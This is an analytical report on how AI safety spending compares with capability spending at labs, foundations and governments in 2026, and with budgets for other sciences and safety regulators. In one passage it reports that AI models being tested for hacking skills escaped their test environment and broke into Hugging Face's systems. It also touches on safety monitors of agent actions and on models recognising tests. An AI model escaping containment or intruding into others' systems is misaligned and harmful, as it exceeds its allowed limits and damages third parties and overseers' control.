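Anthropic published its costs on 26 October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue was $16.286 billion and the operating loss was $693 million, so compute and infrastructure made up slightly more than half of operating costs. The net loss was $80.748 billion, but $72.388 billion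 of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which was not spending on computing or research.

The bill then grew quickly. Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies, puts it at $9.863 billion for the third quarter, more than for the whole first half. Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Anthropic said its margins had fallen mainly because of $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than compute under long contracts.

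As Sacra points out, the compute expense includes more than the cost of serving customers, so it is too broad to measure either that cost or capability spending. The 2025 split doesn't help much in dividing it. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 60% of revenue that year. At the same rate, it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire compute expense. Unless the press reports behind the 2025 figures defined costs differently, Anthropic must now spend less on compute for each dollar that customers pay.

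If serving customers took 30% of revenue, about $4.1 billion remained for research, training and other infrastructure in those six months; at 45%, only $1.6 billion remained. Either way, counting the full $8.945 billion would seriously overstate capability spending.

Estimates of Anthropic's future compute spending also differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lower figure, while *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Both totals are so far above current spending that they must cover many years.

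Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance these interests doesn't commit the company to spending any particular sum on safety. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the filing plays down both the danger from AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay real costs for safety. That may partly reflect the audience, since a company selling shares has good reason to reassure investors about costs.

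### Anthropic's 6% for safety

A month before the filing, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes data on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic estimated that safety took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

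Anthropic's estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That presumably rules out much of the routine training that makes Claude both helpful and well behaved. The estimate also excludes the compute for Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous material. Both exclusions lower the figure, which Anthropic calls conservative. Leaving out the mixed work seems right if the aim is to measure safety research.

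Anthropic also argues that safety research needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure its share of effort. This is plausible, but a lab could make the same argument however small its safety share was. The argument would be easier to judge with figures for the number of safety researchers and their pay.

The figure also covers only one week. If a large training run was under way, it would have temporarily lowered the safety share without any cut in safety work. A yearly average would be much more useful, and Anthropic says it hopes to keep publishing such figures.

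News reports in IT之家 and EconoTimes agree that safety gets 6% of Anthropic's research compute, but they disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. IT之家 takes it to be safety's share of the compute for research that AI systems carry out, which would be twice safety's share of research compute overall. EconoTimes takes it to be AI-driven work's share of all research compute, in which case it doesn't measure safety research.

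Anthropic published the estimate for a political reason. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and so could help enforce such an agreement. The 6% is the company's own estimate, but Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data, which could let them check the breakdown.

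Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $250 million. This is a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two years and leaves out salaries. Still, the compute for safety research at one company may well cost more than the yearly budgets of the British and American government institutes combined.

### OpenAI's two figures of 20%

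OpenAI has published a larger percentage, but for a different measure. In August 2026, the company said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work adds about 20% to the compute cost of that work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). OpenAI had tightened its precautions after models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts code and AI models.

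The 20% is the cost of running the monitor and doesn't include the safety research that went into designing it. It is also a percentage of the monitored work alone, so if the monitor covered a tenth of OpenAI's compute, it would add only 2% to the total bill.

Anthropic does similar monitoring. In August, one of its systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them, according to IT之家. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so most urgent. This work prevents harm and belongs in a company's safety costs, but counting it as research would raise a lab's safety share whenever its agents became busier, even if its researchers learned nothing new.

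OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold as well. Delaying a flagship model can be very expensive for a company in a close race, but measuring safety spending as a share of research compute leaves out that cost.

OpenAI's earlier figure of 20% did refer to research. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been struggling to get compute. That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI had never provided the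 promised 20% and had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would soon have become small. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had compute equal to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. A fifth of the 2023 amount is about 21,000 chips, or 1.2% of the total at the end of 2025. The compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips still on order, so the true share could have been several times higher. The wording still matters to anyone setting a minimum share for safety, because a fixed amount based on past compute soon shrinks as a share of the total when a company adds chips this quickly.

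### The other labs

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published a safety share comparable to Anthropic's. For most of them, even total computing capacity is uncertain. Epoch AI says that OpenAI is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its capacity over several years, measured in electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares, but Epoch AI's breakdown of those accounts has no category for safety.

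Anthropic's 6% figure covers one week at one company that tells investors it is committed to AI safety, so it would be risky to assume that other labs match it. They may spend less, or they may spend more and classify it differently, and outsiders have no good way to tell.

### Foundations

Foundations and private donors publish more about their safety spending than companies do. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The amounts below are approximate, and those for 2026 are mid-year projections.

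| $ million for AI safety | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

On these figures, foundation funding will more than triple in a year. The expected total for 2026 is more than eleven times the yearly amount for all the British safety items in the previous section. Private donors now give much more to AI safety than the governments whose budgets are public.

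A few funders provide most of the philanthropic money for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, supplied 74% of the 2025 total. Its share should fall to 56% in 2026, but only because two other large funders are growing, and the top three should still provide 90%. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which together with Coefficient Giving made up 80% of the 2025 total. If Tallinn, Tuna and Moskovitz changed their minds, the field could lose most of its philanthropic money. Researchers whose ideas don't appeal to these funders have few other foundations to ask.

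The 2026 projections are much less certain than the 2025 figures, and three funders account for 92% of the expected increase. Longview's website showed a total of $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The projection doubles that half-year increase, so it would be too high if a few unusually large gifts came early in the year. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million of grants by the summer and planned to give away $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes. The $250 million for AI safety is an estimate of its share of that $1 billion.

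The totals in the table also depend on how safety is defined. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cyber security and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models. Only model safety clearly fits a narrow definition of AI safety research. Other funders pay for policy work and for training people who want to enter the field. BlueDot Impact, for instance, began as a training organisation. Technical research therefore receives less than these totals, perhaps much less.

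The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient Giving donates to BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own, and the backers of Lightcone Commons include Tallinn and Moskovitz. These overlaps are small compared with the total. The table may leave out more money than it counts twice, because the $400 million for Coefficient Giving includes only grants it has made public. The table also omits smaller funders such as the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which has raised about $30 million over three years.

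Foundations also fund capability work, although the amount is hard to determine. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has a $10 million programme on the science of AI safety. Its wider AI portfolio focuses more on beneficial uses of AI and on making AI more capable.

More philanthropic money may soon come from the AI companies' success. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI, so it can give more when investors expect OpenAI's models to sell well. Anthropic recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra. That money could go to any cause, but if a tenth went to AI safety, that would be about $200 million, more than any funder in the table except the top three expects to give in 2026.

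## How the ratio of safety to capability spending is worked out

Published estimates of capability spending range from about $16 to $10,000 for every dollar spent on safety research. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's estimate that safety takes 6% of its research compute, which leaves 94% for everything else. The higher figure compares the AI industry's worldwide spending with about $10 million of public money. The two estimates hardly conflict, because they measure different things. Even for a single year, the ratio depends greatly on which figures are used.

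### One year, nine ratios

These amounts are estimates for 2026, based on the budgets in the previous two sections. Government funding for safety comes to about $120 million: $81 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, $20 million for ARIA's Safeguarded AI, $10 million for NIST's AI centre, $7 million for Canada's institute and less than $1 million for India's programme. The total leaves out the extra money Britain promised in October, since the institute can hardly have spent much of it yet.

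Foundations expect to give $1.78 billion, which brings the total to $1.9 billion. Companies' own work is harder to add because only Anthropic has published the share it devotes to safety. Anthropic's compute bill for the year will be about $29 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third. Its accounts for the first half suggest that research and training took between 18% and 46% of the bill. A third, which is near the middle of that range, would be roughly $10 billion for the year. OpenAI's research and training compute comes to about $25 billion. If both labs spend 6% of this combined $35 billion on safety, the total rises by $2.1 billion to $4 billion.

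There are also three possible figures for capability spending. The first is the capital expenditure of the five biggest American spenders, up to $828 billion. The second is the two labs' spending on research and training compute, minus the 6% for safety, which comes to $33 billion. The third is what the four governments spend on developing and using AI, about $2.35 billion. The table shows each figure per dollar of safety spending.

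| Safety spending counted | Five companies' capital expenditure | Two labs' capability compute | Four governments' AI development and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments only ($0.12 billion) | 6,900 | 275 | 20 |
| Governments and foundations ($1.9 billion) | 440 | 17 | 1.2 |
| Governments, foundations and two labs ($4 billion) | 210 | 8 | 0.6 |

The nine ratios in the table all describe the same year, but the highest is more than 11,000 times the lowest. The choice of what to count as capability spending changes the ratio by a factor of about 350, compared with a factor of 33 for safety spending. Disagreements about the ratio are therefore mostly about what to count as capability spending.

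Some of these comparisons make little sense. The 0.6 in the bottom right corner compares mostly private safety money with public spending on AI, so it does not show that the world spends more on safety than on capabilities. The 6,900 in the top left corner compares a few government safety budgets with private companies' spending on data centres. Government spending on capabilities is 20 times government spending on safety, but that includes a doubtful item, the American pledge for AI in science, most of which pays for using AI. Without it, the ratio is 11 to 1.

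Capital expenditure is the worst of the three measures of capability spending, because it covers far more than research and buys equipment that lasts for years. At Alphabet's depreciation rates, $828 billion of equipment costs $95 billion to $132 billion a year. Using that annual cost would cut the ratio from 6,900 to roughly 800 to 1,100, before adding the cost of older equipment.

For the field as a whole, the best comparison is probably between all safety spending and capability compute at all the frontier labs. The estimates here assume that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI together use as much research compute as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If all five labs matched Anthropic's 6% for safety, capability compute would be about 11 times safety spending. If the other four gave safety only 1%, and only half of the foundations' money went to technical research, it would be about 31 times.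 Nobody outside the labs can narrow this range much. The range also leaves out salaries for both safety and capability work.

### Where the published figures came from

The earliest tallies came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good. The Centre for Effective Altruism put all AI safety spending at about $9 million for 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours found about $40 million for 2019, counting only the movement's own money. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020), a book on threats to humanity's survival, that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing risks from AI in 2020.

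Governments and foundations now expect to spend 38 to 190 times as much in a year as Ord estimated. His range was reasonable at the time, and people still repeat it, but it is useful only as a historical estimate.

A later figure is also out of date. The pseudonymous post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives global safety spending as "just over $100m" for 2024, but the foundations' total for 2025 was already more than five times that. The post's headline finding is a shortfall of 3,000 to 15,000 times, or more than three "OOMs" (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). This compares actual safety spending with the amount that an economist's model recommends for the United States alone, so it is not a ratio of capability to safety spending.

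One estimate in the forum discussion *Couldn’t the money spent on AI safety research be better spend on, say, AI research?* puts funding for AI research at something like 100 times that for AI safety research, so only about 1% of the effort goes into making sure AI does what it should. The discussion also contains an argument against separating the two. Civil engineers don't treat "building bridges that don't fall down" as a speciality, because it is part of the job. If AI developers worked the same way, there would be no separate safety budget to measure.

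The figure of 10,000 to 1 has the weakest basis. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page, credits it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The page sets the figure beside estimates of more than $100 billion in company spending and about $10 million in public safety research, and dividing $100 billion by $10 million gives 10,000. It is unclear whether Russell calculated it this way. But the same page lists $10 million for the American safety institute alone, $100 million for the British one and $50 million for the Canadian one. It also estimates all safety research worldwide at $250 million to $400 million, which would make the ratio between 250 and 400 to 1, or 25 to 40 times smaller.

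Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*, an online guide to AI trends, puts the ratio between 200 and 1,200 and says the result "depends on how you count". A range shows this uncertainty better than a single number would. The lower end is close to the 210 in the table above, which suggests a broad measure of industry spending. Anyone quoting a ratio from this range still needs to know what was counted.

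### The main sources of error

Double counting is now one of the least serious errors in totalling safety grants, though it is the one people mention most. For example, the National Science Foundation ran a $20 million safety programme in 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Adding the whole programme to Open Philanthropy's grants would have counted the $5 million twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, also got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. When the whole field received a few tens of millions of dollars a year, such overlaps could badly distort the total. Today even $100 million of overlap would change the government and foundation total by only about 5%.

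Double counting causes a larger error on the capability side. OpenAI and Anthropic will together spend about $79 billion on compute in 2026. Adding this to the $828 billion of capital expenditure raises the total by almost 10%, largely by counting rented chips twice.

Counting multi-year grants in the year they were awarded distorts annual totals. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A tally by grant date shows $11 million in 2021 and nothing afterwards, although the average is $2.2 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety also appear to jump from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was a single grant to OpenAI for general support. That grant is also awkward to count as safety spending because OpenAI later became one of the world's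 biggest spenders on capabilities.

Pledges of AI spending cause the same problem. The table spreads the US government's $5 billion for AI in science over five years. If all of it counted towards 2026, the ratio of governments' AI spending to their safety spending would rise from 20 to about 53.

Work that serves both safety and capabilities can change the ratio more than either of these errors. Anthropic leaves such work out of its 6%. If, for illustration, it made up another 10% of research compute, counting it as safety would change the ratio from 16 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

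*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes slowing AI development by limiting the compute that goes into capabilities, classifies compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. In its hypothetical example of what a lab might disclose, 64% of all compute goes to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to programs that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. The ratio of capability research to other research is 16 to 1, the same as Anthropic's ratio, but a hypothetical example can't confirm Anthropic's figure. Counting the misuse checks as safety would halve the ratio to 8 to 1.

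Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capability work is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They would rather classify harmless work as capability work than let a lab hide real capability research under another name. This is sensible for a rule that companies have an incentive to evade, but ratios based on disclosures under such a rule would overstate capability spending by design. These ratios would not be comparable with ratios that split mixed work evenly.

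Even a well-audited disclosure might not measure safety's share very precisely. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6% when companies are trying to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that their example lab devotes to non-capability research. It would still be small enough to let auditors enforce a cap on capability research, which is what the scheme was designed for.

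The largest gap in the data is what companies don't disclose. The table uses Anthropic's safety share as the estimate for OpenAI's. If OpenAI's true share were 1%, the two-lab ratio in the bottom row would rise from 8 to about 12, and if it were 15%, the ratio would fall to about 5.

The cost of university research is just as hard to estimate, and students and volunteers may do some of the work unpaid. One rough estimate put the academic contribution in 2023 at between $220,000 and $64 million. The lower figure covered only academics connected with effective altruism. The range is so wide mostly because people disagree about which academics do safety research.

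### Counting people and chips instead

Headcounts avoid some of these problems, but the available ones are old and rough. The estimates below date from 2023.

| Company | Employees | Estimated safety staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | 0.3–1.2% |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | 0.4–1.6% |
| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | 6–24% |

The three companies together had one safety researcher for every 38 to 157 other employees. The others included lawyers, managers and sales staff, so safety's share of research staff must have been higher. The estimates for each company also span a fourfold range, because outsiders had to guess who was working on safety. The companies have changed so much since then that the table is a poor guide to their staff today.

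Estimating spending from headcount can also give a misleading picture of how it has changed over time. The same 2023 exercise multiplied the size of each safety team by roughly twice its typical salary, to allow for overheads. Including a fourth company, Conjecture, the total was about $32 million a year. The worked example for 2026 has $2.1 billion for two labs, 65 times as much. Some of that increase is real, but the earlier figure is based on the cost of staff and the later one on the cost of chips, so comparing them doesn't show how much spending grew.

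Choosing a different total can change one company's share just as much. If the 6% applied to 2025, Anthropic's safety compute would have cost about $250 million that year. Epoch AI puts the company's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. Safety compute would then be 2.6% of all costs, a ratio of 1 to 38 instead of 1 to 16. Safety's true share would be higher, because the $9.7 billion includes the salaries of safety researchers and the $250 million doesn't.

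Counting published papers is the least reliable method for frontier labs, though it is easy. These labs publish much of their safety work but keep private most of the work that would help a competitor build a better model. A lab could therefore look devoted to safety on its research page while using nearly all its chips for other work.

Compute is the best of these units for comparing the work of frontier labs, because chips are the main input to capability research and companies already record their use. Money is better for comparing governments and foundations, which mostly pay for people. Headcount would be a useful check on both if labs published it with a clear definition of who is included.

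### Whether the ratio matters

A low ratio of safety to capability spending doesn't prove that safety research is neglected. Training a frontier model requires a data centre, while a researcher designing a test for deception may need only a laptop and access to a finished model. If safety research mostly needs people, it could receive all the money it can use and still get far less than labs spend on chips. The ratio also changes for reasons unrelated to research, such as the price of compute. Anthropic recently paid above its usual rates for short-term compute. If chip prices doubled and a lab kept buying the same number, capability spending would rise sharply without making any model better.

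The ratio also doesn't show what an additional dollar would achieve, which a funder needs to know. It could be 100 to 1 whether the field mainly lacks researchers or money. Raising money is easier than training experienced researchers, and 80,000 Hours has argued that a lack of talent limits the field more than a lack of funds. If that is right, doubling budgets tomorrow would mainly raise salaries. But a shortage of researchers can itself result from a shortage of training places and secure jobs, which cost money. The Alignment Project's first round funded about one in thirteen applications, which suggests that some research capacity was going unused.

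The ratio can also stay the same while safety research loses funding. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the frontier labs lost 80% of their value or revenue within two years. Chen suspects that major safety donors have much of their wealth in AI, so their giving could fall along with the labs' spending. If both fell by 80%, the ratio would not change, but safety researchers would lose their jobs. One of Chen's commenters replied that safety funding might matter less in that case, because AI would advance more slowly. However, teams that had broken up would be hard to rebuild if progress resumed.

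Still, safety research increasingly needs compute as well as people. Studying how a large model behaves under training requires training large models, and OpenAI's superalignment team complained of too little compute before it closed. AI agents also do a growing share of research, and as they take over researchers' work, spending shifts from salaries to compute. A safety team with few chips will then be able to run few agents, so the compute ratio will become a closer measure of research effort.

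Growth rates are another reason to watch the ratio. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Foundations' safety giving should also more than triple in 2026, so private donors are roughly keeping pace, but governments are not. If a public safety budget stays flat, its ratio to Anthropic's compute spending falls by three-quarters every year. The falling ratio matters if new capabilities create new safety problems, since tests that worked on last year's models may fail on models that can recognise a test.

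What a given ratio means also depends on how fast capabilities advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among safety research, capability research and customers. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates if the extra compute for safety comes from customers, but if it comes from capability research, they arrive later and safety researchers have longer to prepare for each one.

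The ratio is nearly the same whether a lab takes extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research, although only the second slows the lab down. The example lab uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 4% for other research. If that 4% is all safety work, moving another 4% to safety from customers gives a capability-to-safety ratio of 8 to 1, and moving it from capability research gives 7.5 to 1.

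In Gan's baseline, shifting compute from customers to safety early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. These results aren't forecasts, because the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces risk are both assumptions. But they show that when the safety work happens, and what it displaces, can matter as much as its share of the total.

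Despite these weaknesses, some people want to turn the ratio into a target. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has discussed reserving some compute for safety work as one use for its measurements. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes 25%, a figure taken from nuclear power, where safety often makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost. ECI is Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169.

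The analogy is weak because a nuclear plant's safety spending mainly protects that plant. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab is monitoring and misuse checks, which are a separate expense from research into how AI systems fail. A 25% target would therefore need to specify which of these it covers. The example lab would start from 8% if misuse checks counted and from 4% if they didn't, and a lab could meet a loosely worded target by running more checks on its customers without doing any more safety research.

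## How AI safety budgets compare with other publicly funded science

The AI safety programmes with clear public budgets, in Britain, the United States, Canada and India, together cost about $120 million a year. Most public science budgets are far larger, though one physics experiment costs less. The table uses exchange rates of $1.25 to the Swiss franc and $1.17 to the euro.

| Budget | Period | $ million | Multiple of $120 million |
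|---|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Fiscal 2026 | 48,716 | 406 |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | Fiscal 2026 | 8,750 | 73 |
| CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | 2025 | 1,750 | 15 |
| Europe's share of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor | 2026 | 1,270 | 11 |
| US fusion research | Fiscal 2026 | 806 | 7 |
| LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory | About 2025 | 48 | 0.4 |

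The two agencies at the top are poor comparisons because they fund whole branches of science, while AI safety is one small field. Budgets for a single field or instrument are a fairer comparison, and they are at most 15 times as large as the AI safety budget. The gap also depends on counting only government funding. Adding the $1.78 billion that foundations expect to give in 2026 brings the AI safety total to $1.9 billion, slightly more than CERN spends in a year, though the technical research within that total probably costs less than CERN.

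### What the science budgets pay for

CERN runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre particle collider near Geneva. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) gives total spending of CHF 1,398 million. Staff cost CHF 651 million, and fellows and graduates, whom CERN lists under materials, cost another CHF 117 million, so people account for about 55% of the budget. Of the same total, CERN spent CHF 1,071 million on running the laboratory and its experiments and CHF 327 million on new projects. About half of the project spending went to upgrades to the collider and its detectors.

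CERN's income is unusually steady. A treaty commits its members to contribute, and CERN's *2026 annual contributions* lists CHF 1,232 million from 25 countries, almost the same as the year before. When CERN waived Ukraine's payment for 2025, the member states covered the missing CHF 1 million in proportion to their shares. Britain's share for 2026 is 15%, or CHF 186 million, nearly three times the £60 million a year that the British government had planned for its AI Security Institute.

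ITER's funding is less steady because most of it pays for construction. The EU, the US, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea are building the fusion reactor in southern France. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that delivers Europe's share, budgeted payments of €1,087 million for 2026, up from the €642 million it paid in 2024. About 85% of the 2026 budget is for building ITER and 7% is for staff. The staff share is €76 million, not much more than the AI Security Institute's whole planned budget, so most of the gap between the two budgets is spending on magnets, buildings and machinery.

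The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows the US contribution to ITER falling from $200 million in fiscal 2025 to $171 million in 2026, with a request for $77.5 million in 2027. The White House calls ITER "overbudget" and wants to put the savings into American fusion technology.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIH mainly make grants. According to the NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), it expected to make 5,800 research grants in fiscal 2025, averaging $192,400 a year for three years, or about $580,000 per grant. That is close to the Alignment Project's average of £450,000. But the NSF expected to fund 18% of research proposals, while the Alignment Project funded less than 8% of applications.

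The same document lists $965 million for AI in fiscal 2025, covering research, education and equipment. Some of this presumably supports safety. The total is eight times what the four governments spend on their safety programmes.

A science agency's budget can grow and still lose value to inflation. The NSF's appropriation rose 43% between 2008 and 2026, from $6.1 billion to $8.75 billion, while American consumer prices rose by about half. Researchers can also lose funding in a year when Congress protects the budget. The NIH has $48.7 billion for fiscal 2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026). But APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026) reported that by April the agency had made only about 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 by that point in earlier years.

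LIGO can support a lot of science on a small budget because its instrument has already been paid for. Its two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, pick up ripples in space from events such as colliding black holes. The National Science Foundation spent $45 million on LIGO in fiscal 2023, mostly to run and improve the detectors, and more than 1,500 scientists take part. But a single budget decision can threaten the whole project. In 2025 the administration proposed cutting LIGO's funding from $48 million to $29 million and closing one detector, according to Gizmodo's *Trump's Cuts Threaten Nobel-Winning Observatory That Detected Colliding Black Holes*. The 2027 request would keep both detectors open "at reduced tempo".

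These comparisons show that governments can sustain research budgets much larger than those for AI safety, for decades and without any commercial return, but they don't establish how much AI safety research should get. CERN's budget, for example, is large because colliders are expensive, and nobody set it by weighing particle physics against other uses of the money.

Basic science also has no deadline. Construction of LIGO began in the 1990s, and it detected its first gravitational wave in 2015. The result would have been just as valuable five years later. AI safety researchers don't have that freedom, because a test for deception is much less useful after companies have released the models it was meant to catch. This urgency is a reason to spend sooner, but it doesn't mean the field could spend a CERN-sized budget well next year.

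### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

Safety regulators are closer to AI safety institutes in purpose, since both exist to prevent harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses and inspects reactors and other users of radioactive material. It requested $892.3 million for fiscal 2027, just over 8% less than in 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less*. That puts the 2026 budget at about $970 million.

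The Federal Aviation Administration had about $1.6 billion for aviation safety in fiscal 2023, mainly for staff who certify aircraft and inspect airlines. The Food and Drug Administration spent a little over $2 billion that year on regulating human medicines, including reviewing new drugs and checking those already on sale.

The next table shows each budget divided by a measure of industry spending. The figures for industry and for the aviation and medicines regulators are approximate and date from 2022 or 2023.

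| Industry | Public safety spending | Industry spending used for comparison | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | $970 million | About $25 billion to run the country's reactors | 4% |
| US aviation | $1.6 billion | More than $200 billion in passenger airlines' operating costs | Under 1% |
| US medicines | Just over $2 billion | About $100 billion of research by large drug companies | 2% |
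| AI | $120 million | $35 billion of research and training compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.3% |

AI has the lowest share, and it would be lower still if the last row included other labs. To match the 2% for medicines, governments would have to spend about $700 million a year. The denominators for nuclear and aviation cover the cost of running an industry, while those for medicines and AI cover only the cost of developing products, so the table supports a rough ranking at most.

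The comparison also leaves out what companies spend on safety, which is usually much more than the regulator's budget. In nuclear power, safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital cost, and the proposal for a 25% compute target is based on this figure. Airlines spend roughly a tenth of their operating costs on maintenance. Drug companies spend about half of their research money on clinical trials, which test whether a medicine is safe and effective.

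Clinical trials are the most useful of these comparisons for interpreting Anthropic's 6%, which leaves out work that also improves capabilities. A drug company applying the same rule would leave out most of its trials, and its safety share would fall sharply even if it had tested every product on thousands of patients. The difference between 6% and "about half" is therefore partly due to accounting. It also reflects a difference in practice, because a drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the trial results, and most AI developers face no equivalent requirement.

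Industry fees complicate the comparison further. In the United States, nuclear licence holders must by law pay most of their regulator's budget, and drug companies' fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of regulating medicines. Fees supply about nine-tenths of the European Medicines Agency's budget. Taxpayers therefore contribute much less to safety in these industries than the regulators' total budgets, whereas they fund almost all of the government AI safety work counted here.

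Regulators in mature fields also know much more about the hazards. Nuclear engineers can describe how a reactor core melts and calculate how much cooling prevents it. Drug regulators can ask for a trial with a set number of patients and a fixed measure of success. AI safety researchers have no agreed test that would show a model won't deceive its users, so they have to spend much of their money inventing methods rather than applying them.

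Research budgets are therefore a better match than regulators' budgets, and they make AI safety look less neglected. The EU's nuclear research programme has €108 million over 2026 and 2027 for fission, safety and radiation protection, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *€330 M investment to accelerate fusion energy and support nuclear technologies*. That is about $63 million a year, less than the AI Security Institute's planned $81 million. The EU figure excludes national programmes and the EU's own laboratories, so total public spending on nuclear safety research in Europe is higher. But reactor safety has had 70 years of work, and AI safety, a younger field with less settled methods, could reasonably need more money.

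The cost of inspection also depends on how much there is to inspect. The US has more than 90 working reactors and thousands of airliners, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models. A small team could examine every major release, so a low share of industry spending might be enough for inspection. The case that it is enough for research is weaker, because the difficulty of making a model safe doesn't depend on how many companies build one.

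### The proposed fall in American research funding

In July 2026 the White House's science adviser told Congress that overall federal research funding would decline in 2027, Kovac reported. *The President’s FY27 Budget Request*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against such cuts, puts the proposed cut to federal research and development at $33.7 billion.

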